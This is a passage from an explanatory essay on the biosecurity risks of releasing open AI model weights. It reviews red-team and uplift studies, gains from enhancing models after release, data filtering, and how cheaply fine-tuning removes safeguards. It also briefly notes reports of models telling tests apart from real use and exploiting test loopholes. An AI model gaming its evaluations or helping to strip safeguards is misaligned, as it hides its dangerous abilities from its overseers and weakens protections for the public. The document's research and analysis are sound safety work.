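The study that Ball cited from RAND, an American research organisation, included the comparison group that the hackathon lacked. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and each wrote a plan for a biological attack. In each of the four scenarios, one team had only the internet, while two others had the internet and one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

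Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1, for an unworkable plan, to 9, for a flawless one. RAND multiplied the biological score by the operational score and took the square root to measure overall viability. This kept a plan from doing well on one strength alone. A plan that scored 1 for biology and 9 for operations would get 3 overall, while an ordinary average would give it 5.

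| Access | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and model A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both models combined | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. The experts did not judge any plan satisfactory.

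But twelve plans is a very small sample, and the scores varied widely, so a standard 95% interval for the models' average effect runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. Model A also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. The study therefore tested the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge.

RAND added three teams outside the main comparison. Two had a model but almost no background in biology or language models, and they scored only 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting around safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest score of all. However, only four experts judged its plan, and it skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attribute the third team's strong biology score to careful reading of academic papers, not to the model. They think a team's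 make-up mattered more than whether it had a model.

They also found that the models' most worrying answers generally repeated information easy to find online. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned against treating findings like these as conclusive. The findings concern models that are now more than three years old, and the study covered only planning, with no laboratory work.

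### Public, scattered and unpublished facts

A release makes no permanent difference to a fact that is already public. The contents of a microbiology textbook would remain available if every copy of every model vanished. A model may help people find them faster, but that benefit comes from having the tool. A model could in principle preserve the gist of a document that a government later removed from the internet, but copies of a published paper are about as hard to eliminate as copies of a model, so the model would rarely be the last source left.

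The question is harder to answer when the facts are scattered across many sources. A user who asks a model to combine findings from forty papers may get an account that nobody has written before. If the account is correct and the user posts it online, it becomes as permanent as any other publication. Before anyone asks, the model may not contain the account as a finished statement, only the ability to produce it. A closed model could give the same answer if its safeguards missed the question. The lasting change with open weights is that people can keep assembling such accounts whenever they want.

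How much this matters depends on how long others would otherwise have taken to work out the information. The reporter in Milwaukee needed a week in the library, but about 26 years after the first hydrogen bomb test, only five countries had built one. Warren thought a delay could be valuable even if other countries would eventually work out the design. A release can end that delay, and nobody can restore it afterwards.

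A release is most like publication when the model contains facts that nobody has published. It might contain them if its developer trained it on confidential documents or unpublished laboratory results. Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text, so releasing the weights could permanently disclose those facts, much as leaking the documents would. A model might also work out something new, but a prediction in biology remains a guess until somebody tests it, and a closed model could make the same prediction.

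There is little public evidence that any release has disclosed new dangerous facts. In 2023 Senate testimony quoted in 1a3orn's *Propaganda or Science*, Dario Amodei said that some steps towards a biological attack involve knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that AI systems could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". 1a3orn objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see the data behind this claim. The testimony also doesn't make clear whether the missing knowledge was unpublished facts or practical skill.

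Unpublished facts could still be the most dangerous ones. Gopal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, apart from smallpox, the scientific literature did not yet describe any virus particularly likely to cause a new pandemic if deliberately released. If a laboratory identified one and kept the details private, a model trained on the laboratory's records could reveal information that is not on the internet. Before publishing the weights, the developer would need to check whether the training data included such records.

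## What can people make of the same weights later?

Even a model that contains no new facts can act as a cheap expert, as one of the researchers behind the MIT hackathon argued. A bread recipe gives an oven temperature, but it can't explain why your loaf came out flat. Given a photo of the loaf, a model can respond with a question about how long the dough rested and suggest a change for next time. The suggestion may be wrong, but you can try it and come back with the result.

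A closed model can do this too, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also keep improving it without asking the developer, long after the developer has lost interest.

### How the same file becomes more useful

The easiest improvement is to write a better prompt, the text a user gives the model. Models solve more problems when the prompt includes a few worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction helps partly because a model does a limited amount of calculation for each word fragment it produces, so it can do more calculation over a longer answer.

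A user can also connect the model to a collection of documents. Software finds the passages most relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can draw on papers published after its training ended. More elaborate scaffolding turns the model into an agent, a program that works through a long task in many steps. One copy of the model might write a plan while other copies carry out parts of it and keep notes.

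Users can also use more computation for each answer. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 30% of the time, and its wrong answers are scattered among many alternatives. If a user runs it a hundred times, the most common answer will usually be right.

Fine-tuning goes further by changing the downloaded weights themselves. The training examples can come from a better model that did not exist when those weights were released. In January 2025, DeepSeek used its new R1 model to prepare about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned several older open models on them. One had only 1.5 billion weights, few enough to run on a phone. After fine-tuning, it solved 28.9% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

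These improvements are hard to compare, because ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a general-knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the amount of computing needed to train a model that reaches the improved score without the enhancement, divided by the amount used to train the original model. A gain of 5 means the enhancement raised the score as much as using five times the training compute would have.

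Some of their estimates were as follows:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
| Retrieving relevant text | Over 43 on one test, less on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 times |
| An agent working with several copies of the model | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
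| Rating 100 attempts and submitting the best | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. At that cost, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. If an answer normally costs one cent, a hundredfold increase would ruin a company with millions of users, but a single user would pay only a dollar per answer.

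Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, because they ran no experiments of their own and had to work from scores in other people's papers. Each figure also applies only to particular tests. A calculator, for example, helps a model with arithmetic but doesn't improve its understanding of chemistry, whereas extra training tends to improve a model at most things.

### GPT-J and the calculator

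One case shows how far a published model can move after its release. In June 2021 EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released the weights of a language model called GPT-J. Twenty months later, researchers at Meta described Toolformer, a version of GPT-J that they had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computing used for the original training. Meta's researchers tested the models on a set of elementary maths problems written in words:

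| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-J as released | 7.5% |
| Toolformer with its tools switched off | 14.8% |
| Toolformer with its tools switched on | 40.4% |
| GPT-3, a much larger model, without tools | 14.0% |

Toolformer has the same weights whether its tools are on or off, so the tools account for the rise in its score from 14.8% to 40.4%. Fine-tuning had already roughly doubled GPT-J's original score. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train and still scored lower than Toolformer with tools, so Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain at more than 20. In June 2021, a tester would have found that GPT-J failed more than nine in ten of these problems.

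Newer models show the same pattern. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it published scores for different settings. One setting controls how much reasoning the model writes out before it answers. On the 2025 edition of the competition for secondary-school students, the same weights scored:

| Reasoning effort | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.4% | 72.9% |
| High | 92.5% | 97.9% |

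The tools added 22.5 points at low effort but only 5.4 at high effort, so the gains from different enhancements do not simply add up. At high effort, the model also had few wrong answers left to correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection of expert questions, the score rose from about 5% at low effort without tools to 19% at high effort with them.

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Letting models use more computation for each answer has brought especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

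### Why a release-day test is a lower bound

Suppose a tester tries every method known on release day and records the best score. Anyone with the weights can later use the same method, or a better one if somebody has invented it. People add methods and rarely forget any, so the best available score can rise but should not fall. The release-day score is therefore a lower bound on what people will later get from the weights, and a developer who releases them also releases any improvements that later methods make possible.

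People may also get more out of a closed model after its launch, for example by finding a better way to prompt it a year later. But its developer can test it again and restrict access if the results are worrying. Once the weights are public, more testing can still help people judge the risk, but the developer can no longer restrict access.

Real tests may also miss abilities the model already has. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Testers also have limited time and money, and the people who later download the model may collectively have far more of both.

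Even with this lower bound, a test score can exaggerate how useful a model is, for example if the questions leaked into its training data, and a higher score does not always mean more harm. The lower bound also doesn't show how large the later gains will be. Davidson and colleagues think it is unclear how much the methods can improve a model in total when people combine them. Many methods only work well on models that are already fairly large, so a weak model may stay weak however much scaffolding people add.

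Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means taking protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. For example, if a score of 60 on a test would be dangerous and a developer expects later enhancements to add 15 points, the developer should act when the model scores 45. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same idea to published weights. It says developers should judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced user could get from it through fine-tuning, and should treat it as crossing a danger threshold at a lower released capability than a closed model.

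This seems right in principle, but the number is hard to choose. In the example, a developer that expected 5 points would publish a model scoring 50, while one that expected 25 would hold back a model scoring 40. With GPT-J, a buffer big enough to cover Toolformer's gain would have had to be more than four times the original score. With a buffer that large, developers would also hold back many models that never become dangerous.

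Developers can reduce the uncertainty by modifying a model themselves before anyone else does. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for measuring the real risks of open models, and OpenAI ran some on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four testing standards suited to open models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. For most recent open models, then, the release-day score doesn't come from a serious attempt to find the best result possible at the time.

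### The Virology Capabilities Test

It's less clear whether the tool can help with the practical skill that weapons work requires. SecureBio, a non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure part of that skill. Its 322 questions describe laboratory experiments that have gone wrong or could, and the test-taker has to work out what is happening. To get a typical question right, the test-taker must select every true statement from a list and no false ones, so guessing rarely works.

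Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test in 2025, while the newest AI models score between 55% and 61% without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models when the test came out in April 2025, scored about 44%.

These scores suggest that a model can put into words at least some of what experts learn at the bench. But each question comes with a clear description of the problem and a list of possible answers. A beginner whose experiment has failed has neither, and may not notice the detail that matters.

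In a study by the research division of Scale AI, an American firm, biology novices who took the test with AI help scored 28%, according to the Hindustan Times. This was better than the experts' average, but roughly half what the newest models score alone. Some of the gap may exist because the novices used slightly older models, but some is probably due to how they used them. That part could shrink as people get better at using models or as software helps them ask better questions, and novices would then get more from the same weights.

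Test scores have also become harder to interpret. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in the standard biology tests are no longer informative. Recent gains came mostly in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already called for tests built around the structure of the task, to measure whether a model can guide a user through the key elements of success. The most direct way to measure this is to have beginners use a model while attempting the work in a laboratory.

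### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, did this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, the largest public one of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet. AI models were blocked for one group, while the other could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

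The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories use as a research tool. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which supplies to use, but they could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a participant belonged to.

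| Result | AI models and internet | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell task, counting only people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The models made no detectable difference on the main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance. The result in the last row would normally count as significant, but it deserves some caution because it is one of several secondary comparisons and leaves out people who attended fewer sessions. People in the AI group who succeeded with the cells did so about six days sooner.

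Only nine people completed all the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The ratio between the two groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help might have cut the chance of success to a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimate that AI help makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit is about 85%.

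The AI group also got further before giving up or running out of time. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the last step of the DNA task, so the AI group finished that task less often despite getting further overall. This progress matters for released weights because the trial stopped after eight weeks, while someone with a downloaded model can keep trying for years.

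The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. The AI group placed its first orders sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right things. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it did.

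In mid-2025, a model scored far better on a laboratory troubleshooting test than a beginner using one could perform at the bench. But the laboratory trial covered only those models, and most of the people using them were new to the work. Later models may make fewer errors in sequences, and a program that checks each sequence could catch some of the older models' errors. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

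### Open models and biological software

The trial tested only closed models, so its relevance to released weights depends partly on how capable open models are. In an interview published by RAND, Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, said that her team tested several open-weight models in a 2026 study and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of leading models. The team also found that the models' safeguards were easy and cheap to remove, so many actors could obtain a capable model without safeguards.

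Guerra says that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, and that the risk of the whole process is very hard to test, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it. Hong and colleagues' trial is the most detailed public snapshot of the laboratory work, and it doesn't show that a beginner with an unrestricted model can finish that work.

Biologists have specialised programs, many of them free, for jobs such as predicting a protein's structure. These programs can be difficult to use, but an AI agent built on the released weights might operate them for someone who lacks the training. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents could manage the first interactions with such programs, which could lower the expertise a user needs. They recommend further tests of whether agents can use the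 programs for design work, which is much harder.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to imitate parts of restricted biological programs using public papers, data and code, though the evidence so far covers only the early steps. But someone who downloads a model this year can connect it to biological software that another laboratory publishes next year, without changing the model's weights, so a tester on release day cannot check every combination.

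## Can the dangerous part be left out before release?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could try to leave out whatever makes the model dangerous. A model that had never learned any virology could not reveal any, however cleverly someone questioned it. The release would still be permanent, and the model could still read, explain and combine whatever its holder gave it. How much safer this makes the release depends on how hard it is for the holder to supply the missing facts.

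### Why start with the training data?

Developers usually add safeguards to the weights late in training. They may train the model to decline certain requests, or try "unlearning", which is extra training meant to erase a subject from a finished model. Both tend to suppress the knowledge without removing it, so a little fine-tuning brings it back.

Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it is hard to undo by altering the weights. Developers of new safeguards often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers attack the same models, even the best methods last only several hundred steps. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.) Methods that last longer usually damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

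A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data. This is more reliable than training the model to forget it afterward, because a model can often recover the knowledge from a small amount of related material.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One trained on the unfiltered text, and the others trained on versions from which the researchers had removed material on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

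The filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for words on a list, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. Around 92% of the documents passed this check and went straight into the training set. A small classifier could then sort the rest into documents to keep and documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

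The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged. This cut about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the more specialised text used in the final phase, including a lot of harmless science. A developer who later finds that a filter missed something may have to train the whole model again.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose harmless questions stand in for dangerous knowledge. A model can get 46% right just by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which a model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models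 did about as well as the unfiltered one.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the safeguards added after training but had no effect on the filtered models. Many people fine-tune open models for innocent reasons and could remove such a safeguard without meaning to.

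O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the biology papers to include false information, then mixed these fake papers into the training text. They expected this to make the filtered models even harder to retrain, but it often raised the models' scores on the biology test. They suspect the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biology to pick up on hints in the questions.

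These models were far weaker than the leading ones of 2025, and nobody had trained them to act as assistants. Filtering seems to suit detailed scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training text, but it works less well against behaviour such as producing insults, which takes no special knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering out a whole field of science seems to last better than filtering out a niche topic, and that one attempt to use filtering on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

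### When the missing page is put back

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use biology information supplied in the prompt, even if they hadn't learned it in training. They had a language model write a question about the summary of each of 1,000 biology papers. In the "closed-book" version of the test, the models saw only the question. In the "open-book" version, they also saw the summary, and then the filtered models did well.

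Filtering therefore kept facts out of the weights but did not remove the model's ability to use them. Releasing such a model would disclose less about biology, but anyone with the right papers could give them to the model. Filtering helps most when the missing facts are unpublished, because people who have the model cannot look them up.

The open-book test was deliberately easy, though. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the summary, so a good score shows that the model can read a paragraph and find the answer in it. The test doesn't measure whether the model could notice why an experiment had failed or choose between two papers that disagree. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it without the model.

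Human experts are better than beginners at searching the web for answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues expect that the same may be true of models. As far as they know, nobody has directly tested this by giving filtered and unfiltered large models the same search tools and a complex task. If the filtered model gave much worse help even with search, then filtering would limit how well a model can use the information it finds, as well as what it already knows.

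O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. It did stop models from using the summaries. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the summaries, all the defences failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

The developer of a closed model could apply this result by training the model without the sensitive biology and connecting it to a database of that material only for trusted customers. A developer that publishes the weights cannot control what people connect to the model.

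### Virus data and biological models

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. Evo 2, for example, learns to predict the next letter in a stretch of DNA, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. This excluded the viruses that infect people.

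*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 did poorly as a result at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. In 2025 James Black and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human-infecting viruses. The model then got better at predicting other human viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the virus behind COVID-19 would escape people's immunity.

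But no version of Evo 2 had been trained with the missing viruses, so nobody could say how much of the lost ability had come back. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained their own models with and without viral proteins so they could make this comparison. They used an existing design, ESM-2, which learns to fill in missing parts of a protein, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

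The filter was quite selective. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect, with a score of 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance. On viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest without filtering, but only 0.071 higher with it. On other proteins, the difference was about 0.23 either way. The protection varied between viruses, however. In the largest model, most of the average drop in score from filtering came from retroviruses, and the family that includes influenza showed almost no drop.

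Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then restored the models' performance. The table shows how much computing it took for the filtered models to predict viral proteins as well as the unfiltered ones. An exaFLOP here is a billion billion calculations.

| Number of weights | Computing to restore performance | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–$15 |
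| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–$79 |

The costs assume that a data-centre chip rents for $4 an hour and that the smaller models use it as efficiently as the largest. By a common rule of thumb, restoring the largest model took less than 0.5% of the computing used to train it. The restored models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to someone interested only in viruses.

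Predicting sequences well is far from designing a dangerous virus, let alone making one. A low score also doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, so *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examines the internal representations of the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 as well as its predictions.

### Knowledge in a removable module

Filtering gives a developer one model with one fixed gap in its knowledge. To offer vaccine researchers a version with virology and everyone else a version without it, the developer would have to train twice. Research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" may offer a way around this. Dario Amodei mentioned it in his July 2026 post for Anthropic as one of the methods that might make open models safer.

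*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds small groups of extra units, called modules, to every layer of a model and assigns each module to a sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the model is often frozen. Most of the specialised knowledge should therefore collect in the module. The developer can delete that module before publishing the weights and keep a complete copy for approved users.

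The researchers first tried this on a tiny model trained on children's stories, with modules for topics such as aliens. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on ordinary web text, code and scientific papers, plus material on four subjects that each had their own module: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Because each module can be kept or removed, a single training run gives 16 possible models. They later repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

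The measure compares a model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model, and 0.5 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. In the story experiment, deleting the module for stories about deadlines gave a score of 0.61 on those stories, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without them. Both scores are well above zero because a model can predict much of any story from what it has learned about language in general.

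Deleting modules also worked about as well as filtering in the larger experiments. It did better than filtering when the researchers removed the subject labels from half of the training data. This might happen in practice, since nobody can label everything on the internet. The model then scored only 0.60 on the deleted subjects, compared with 0.85 with filtering. Filtering lets unlabelled virology papers into the general training set, but the modules still seem to absorb much of their content.

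There is much less evidence on tampering. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge with about half a million tokens of text per subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They say this represents a limited attacker and that more data or computing should restore part of the knowledge. Larger models recovered less than smaller ones in this test, which is encouraging, but they caution in a blog post that they measured recovery relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack.

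Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. The company has not used the method in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. The experiments measured only how well models predict text, so they don't show how much a model without its virology module could help someone in a laboratory. Some dangerous knowledge may also be so mixed up with ordinary science that no method can separate the two cleanly. Knowledge of how vaccines work, for example, includes a good deal about viruses.

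### How long can the resistance last?

Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Developers can only hope to make this burdensome, and at present the burden is small. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single run of the strongest attack in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented computing, if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very much, because someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands.

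These were small models, and larger ones may be harder to restore. In the protein experiments, a model with 20 times as many weights took between 32 and 83 times as much computing to restore. If that trend continued, restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost very roughly $10,000 to $70,000, which might stop an amateur acting alone but probably not a group that could also pay for a laboratory. Three sizes of protein model are weak support for such a long extrapolation, however, and Maiwald and colleagues note that an experiment on language models showed a different pattern in the share of training data needed.

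Even if removing a safeguard were expensive at first, it would not stay expensive, because computing tends to get cheaper. Nobody would pay more to remove a safeguard than to train a similar model without it, which limits how much protection any safeguard can give, and the cost of training is falling too. Some attackers lack the skill to fine-tune a large model, but AI systems that write code can increasingly help them. A safeguard that lasts a few years could still be useful if governments spent those years improving other defences.

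The data may be harder to get than the computing power. WMDP, the collection of tests and papers that O'Brien and colleagues drew on, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and it contains only harmless substitutes. Building a dangerous equivalent would take experts willing to help. O'Brien and colleagues think this could become the main obstacle, but they say nobody knows how good such a collection would have to be. Getting the data is much less of an obstacle for Evo 2 and the protein models, because the virus sequences their developers left out are in public databases.

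Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict some of the data that scientists have yet to produce. They propose five levels for information about pathogens. The vast majority of biological data would fall in the lowest level and stay open to everyone. The top level would include measurements of which changes make a virus with pandemic potential spread more easily. Approved researchers would analyze the most sensitive data inside secure computer systems, without taking copies away. During a serious outbreak, officials would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible.

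If restricting the data worked, Bloomfield and colleagues argue, there would be less reason to worry about publishing models, because attackers would lack the data to retrain them. The plan assumes that a model needs the restricted data to gain the dangerous ability. They admit that this is uncertain, since some models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone. The restrictions would also have to come before publication and hold indefinitely. If a sensitive dataset leaked five years from now, people could use it to fine-tune any filtered model they had downloaded by then, and nobody could withdraw the dataset either.

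## What does one release add to what every actor can already do?

Filtering virology out of a model protects nobody if another company has already published an equally capable model with the virology left in, because an attacker will download that one instead. For the same reason, a dangerous release adds less danger if the public already has a model that is as capable. To judge what one release changes, a developer has to work out what people could do without it.

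### The capability floor

For a particular task, the capability floor is the highest score that anyone with a given budget can get from the models released by a certain date, using the methods known by then:

F(t, b) = the maximum of C(m, t, b) over all models m released by date t

C(m, t, b) is the best score that someone with budget b can get from model m at date t. Closed models don't count because their developers can withdraw them.

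Suppose someone with $10,000 can get scores of 35, 48 and 50 on a biology test from three published models. The floor at that budget is 50, the highest of the three, and removing the two weaker models wouldn't change it. If someone with $1 million could fine-tune one of the models to score 58, the floor at that budget would be 58.

What every actor can already do normally only increases, because another release can add to the best capability available but can't reduce it, while methods improve and computing gets cheaper. It could decrease for a while for people on small budgets if chips became scarce.

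A budget is also a rough way to describe an attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A trained virologist with $10,000 will probably get more out of a model than a beginner with the same sum, so in practice the floor differs between attackers.

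### One release, with and without a rival

A release adds the difference between what every actor can do with it and what every actor could have done without it. Nobody can observe what they could have done without it, so any estimate of the difference is always partly a guess.

In an invented example, the floor on some task is 50, and on 1 January a developer publishes a model that scores 60. If the developer had not, a rival would have published an equally good model on 1 June.

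| Period | Floor with the release | Floor without it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| January to May | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| From June | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The developer can never take the weights back, but after five months they no longer add to what every actor can already do. Anything people learned or made with the model in those months may last much longer.

Without a rival, the contribution stays at ten points until somebody else publishes a model that scores 60, which could take years. Zhang cites a 2025 estimate that open models trail closed ones by six months to a year, so if a company released the weights of a leading closed model, the contribution might last about that long.

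The five-month figure assumes that the rival would have kept to the same schedule without the January release. But the rival may have learned from the published weights or hurried its own release to keep up. If its model would otherwise have arrived in December, the January release gave every actor the added capability eleven months sooner.

Now suppose five developers each have a model that scores 60 and plan to publish it on 1 January. Any one release is enough to raise the floor from 50 to 60, so each developer can correctly say that the floor will reach 60 without its release, as long as the other four go ahead. By this measure, no developer contributes anything, yet the floor would have stayed at 50 if all five had held back.

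So one developer's release can add nothing even when a rule for all developers would make a difference of ten points. A single company can reasonably take its competitors' plans as given, but a government that can regulate all five companies can't, because its decision changes what they all do. And if each company publishes only because it expects the others to, those expectations may be the reason every actor can do more.

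### Marginal risk

The contribution measures capability, but people mostly care about harm. A ten-point rise may do little harm if the task is easy to learn from the internet or if good defences exist. The marginal-risk framework that Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 takes account of this. It asks six things about each kind of misuse:

1. Who might carry it out, how, and with what resources?
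2. How large is the risk already, without open models?
3. What defences exist already?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the risk?
5. How easily could people defend against the added risk?
6. What does the analysis assume, and how uncertain is it?

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of the open models of the time to be low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI to find and fix flaws first. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but someone can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and share the result with others who have no skill.

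Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six, including the MIT hackathon study of the 1918 flu virus, left out part of the analysis. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show that open models had increased the risk, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including closed models, web search and a hypothetical release of the same model through a monitored service. Suppose the floor is 50 and a closed model with weak safeguards scores 65. Publishing a model that scores 60 might add little risk today compared with that closed model. But the closed model's developer could improve its safeguards next month, leaving the published model as the best one available to an attacker. Comparison with closed models is therefore a poor way to measure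 what a release adds permanently.

Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework can't determine whether to publish, because it does not weigh the risks against the benefits. It also leaves out risks that nobody has thought of yet.

### From monitoring to support in US policy

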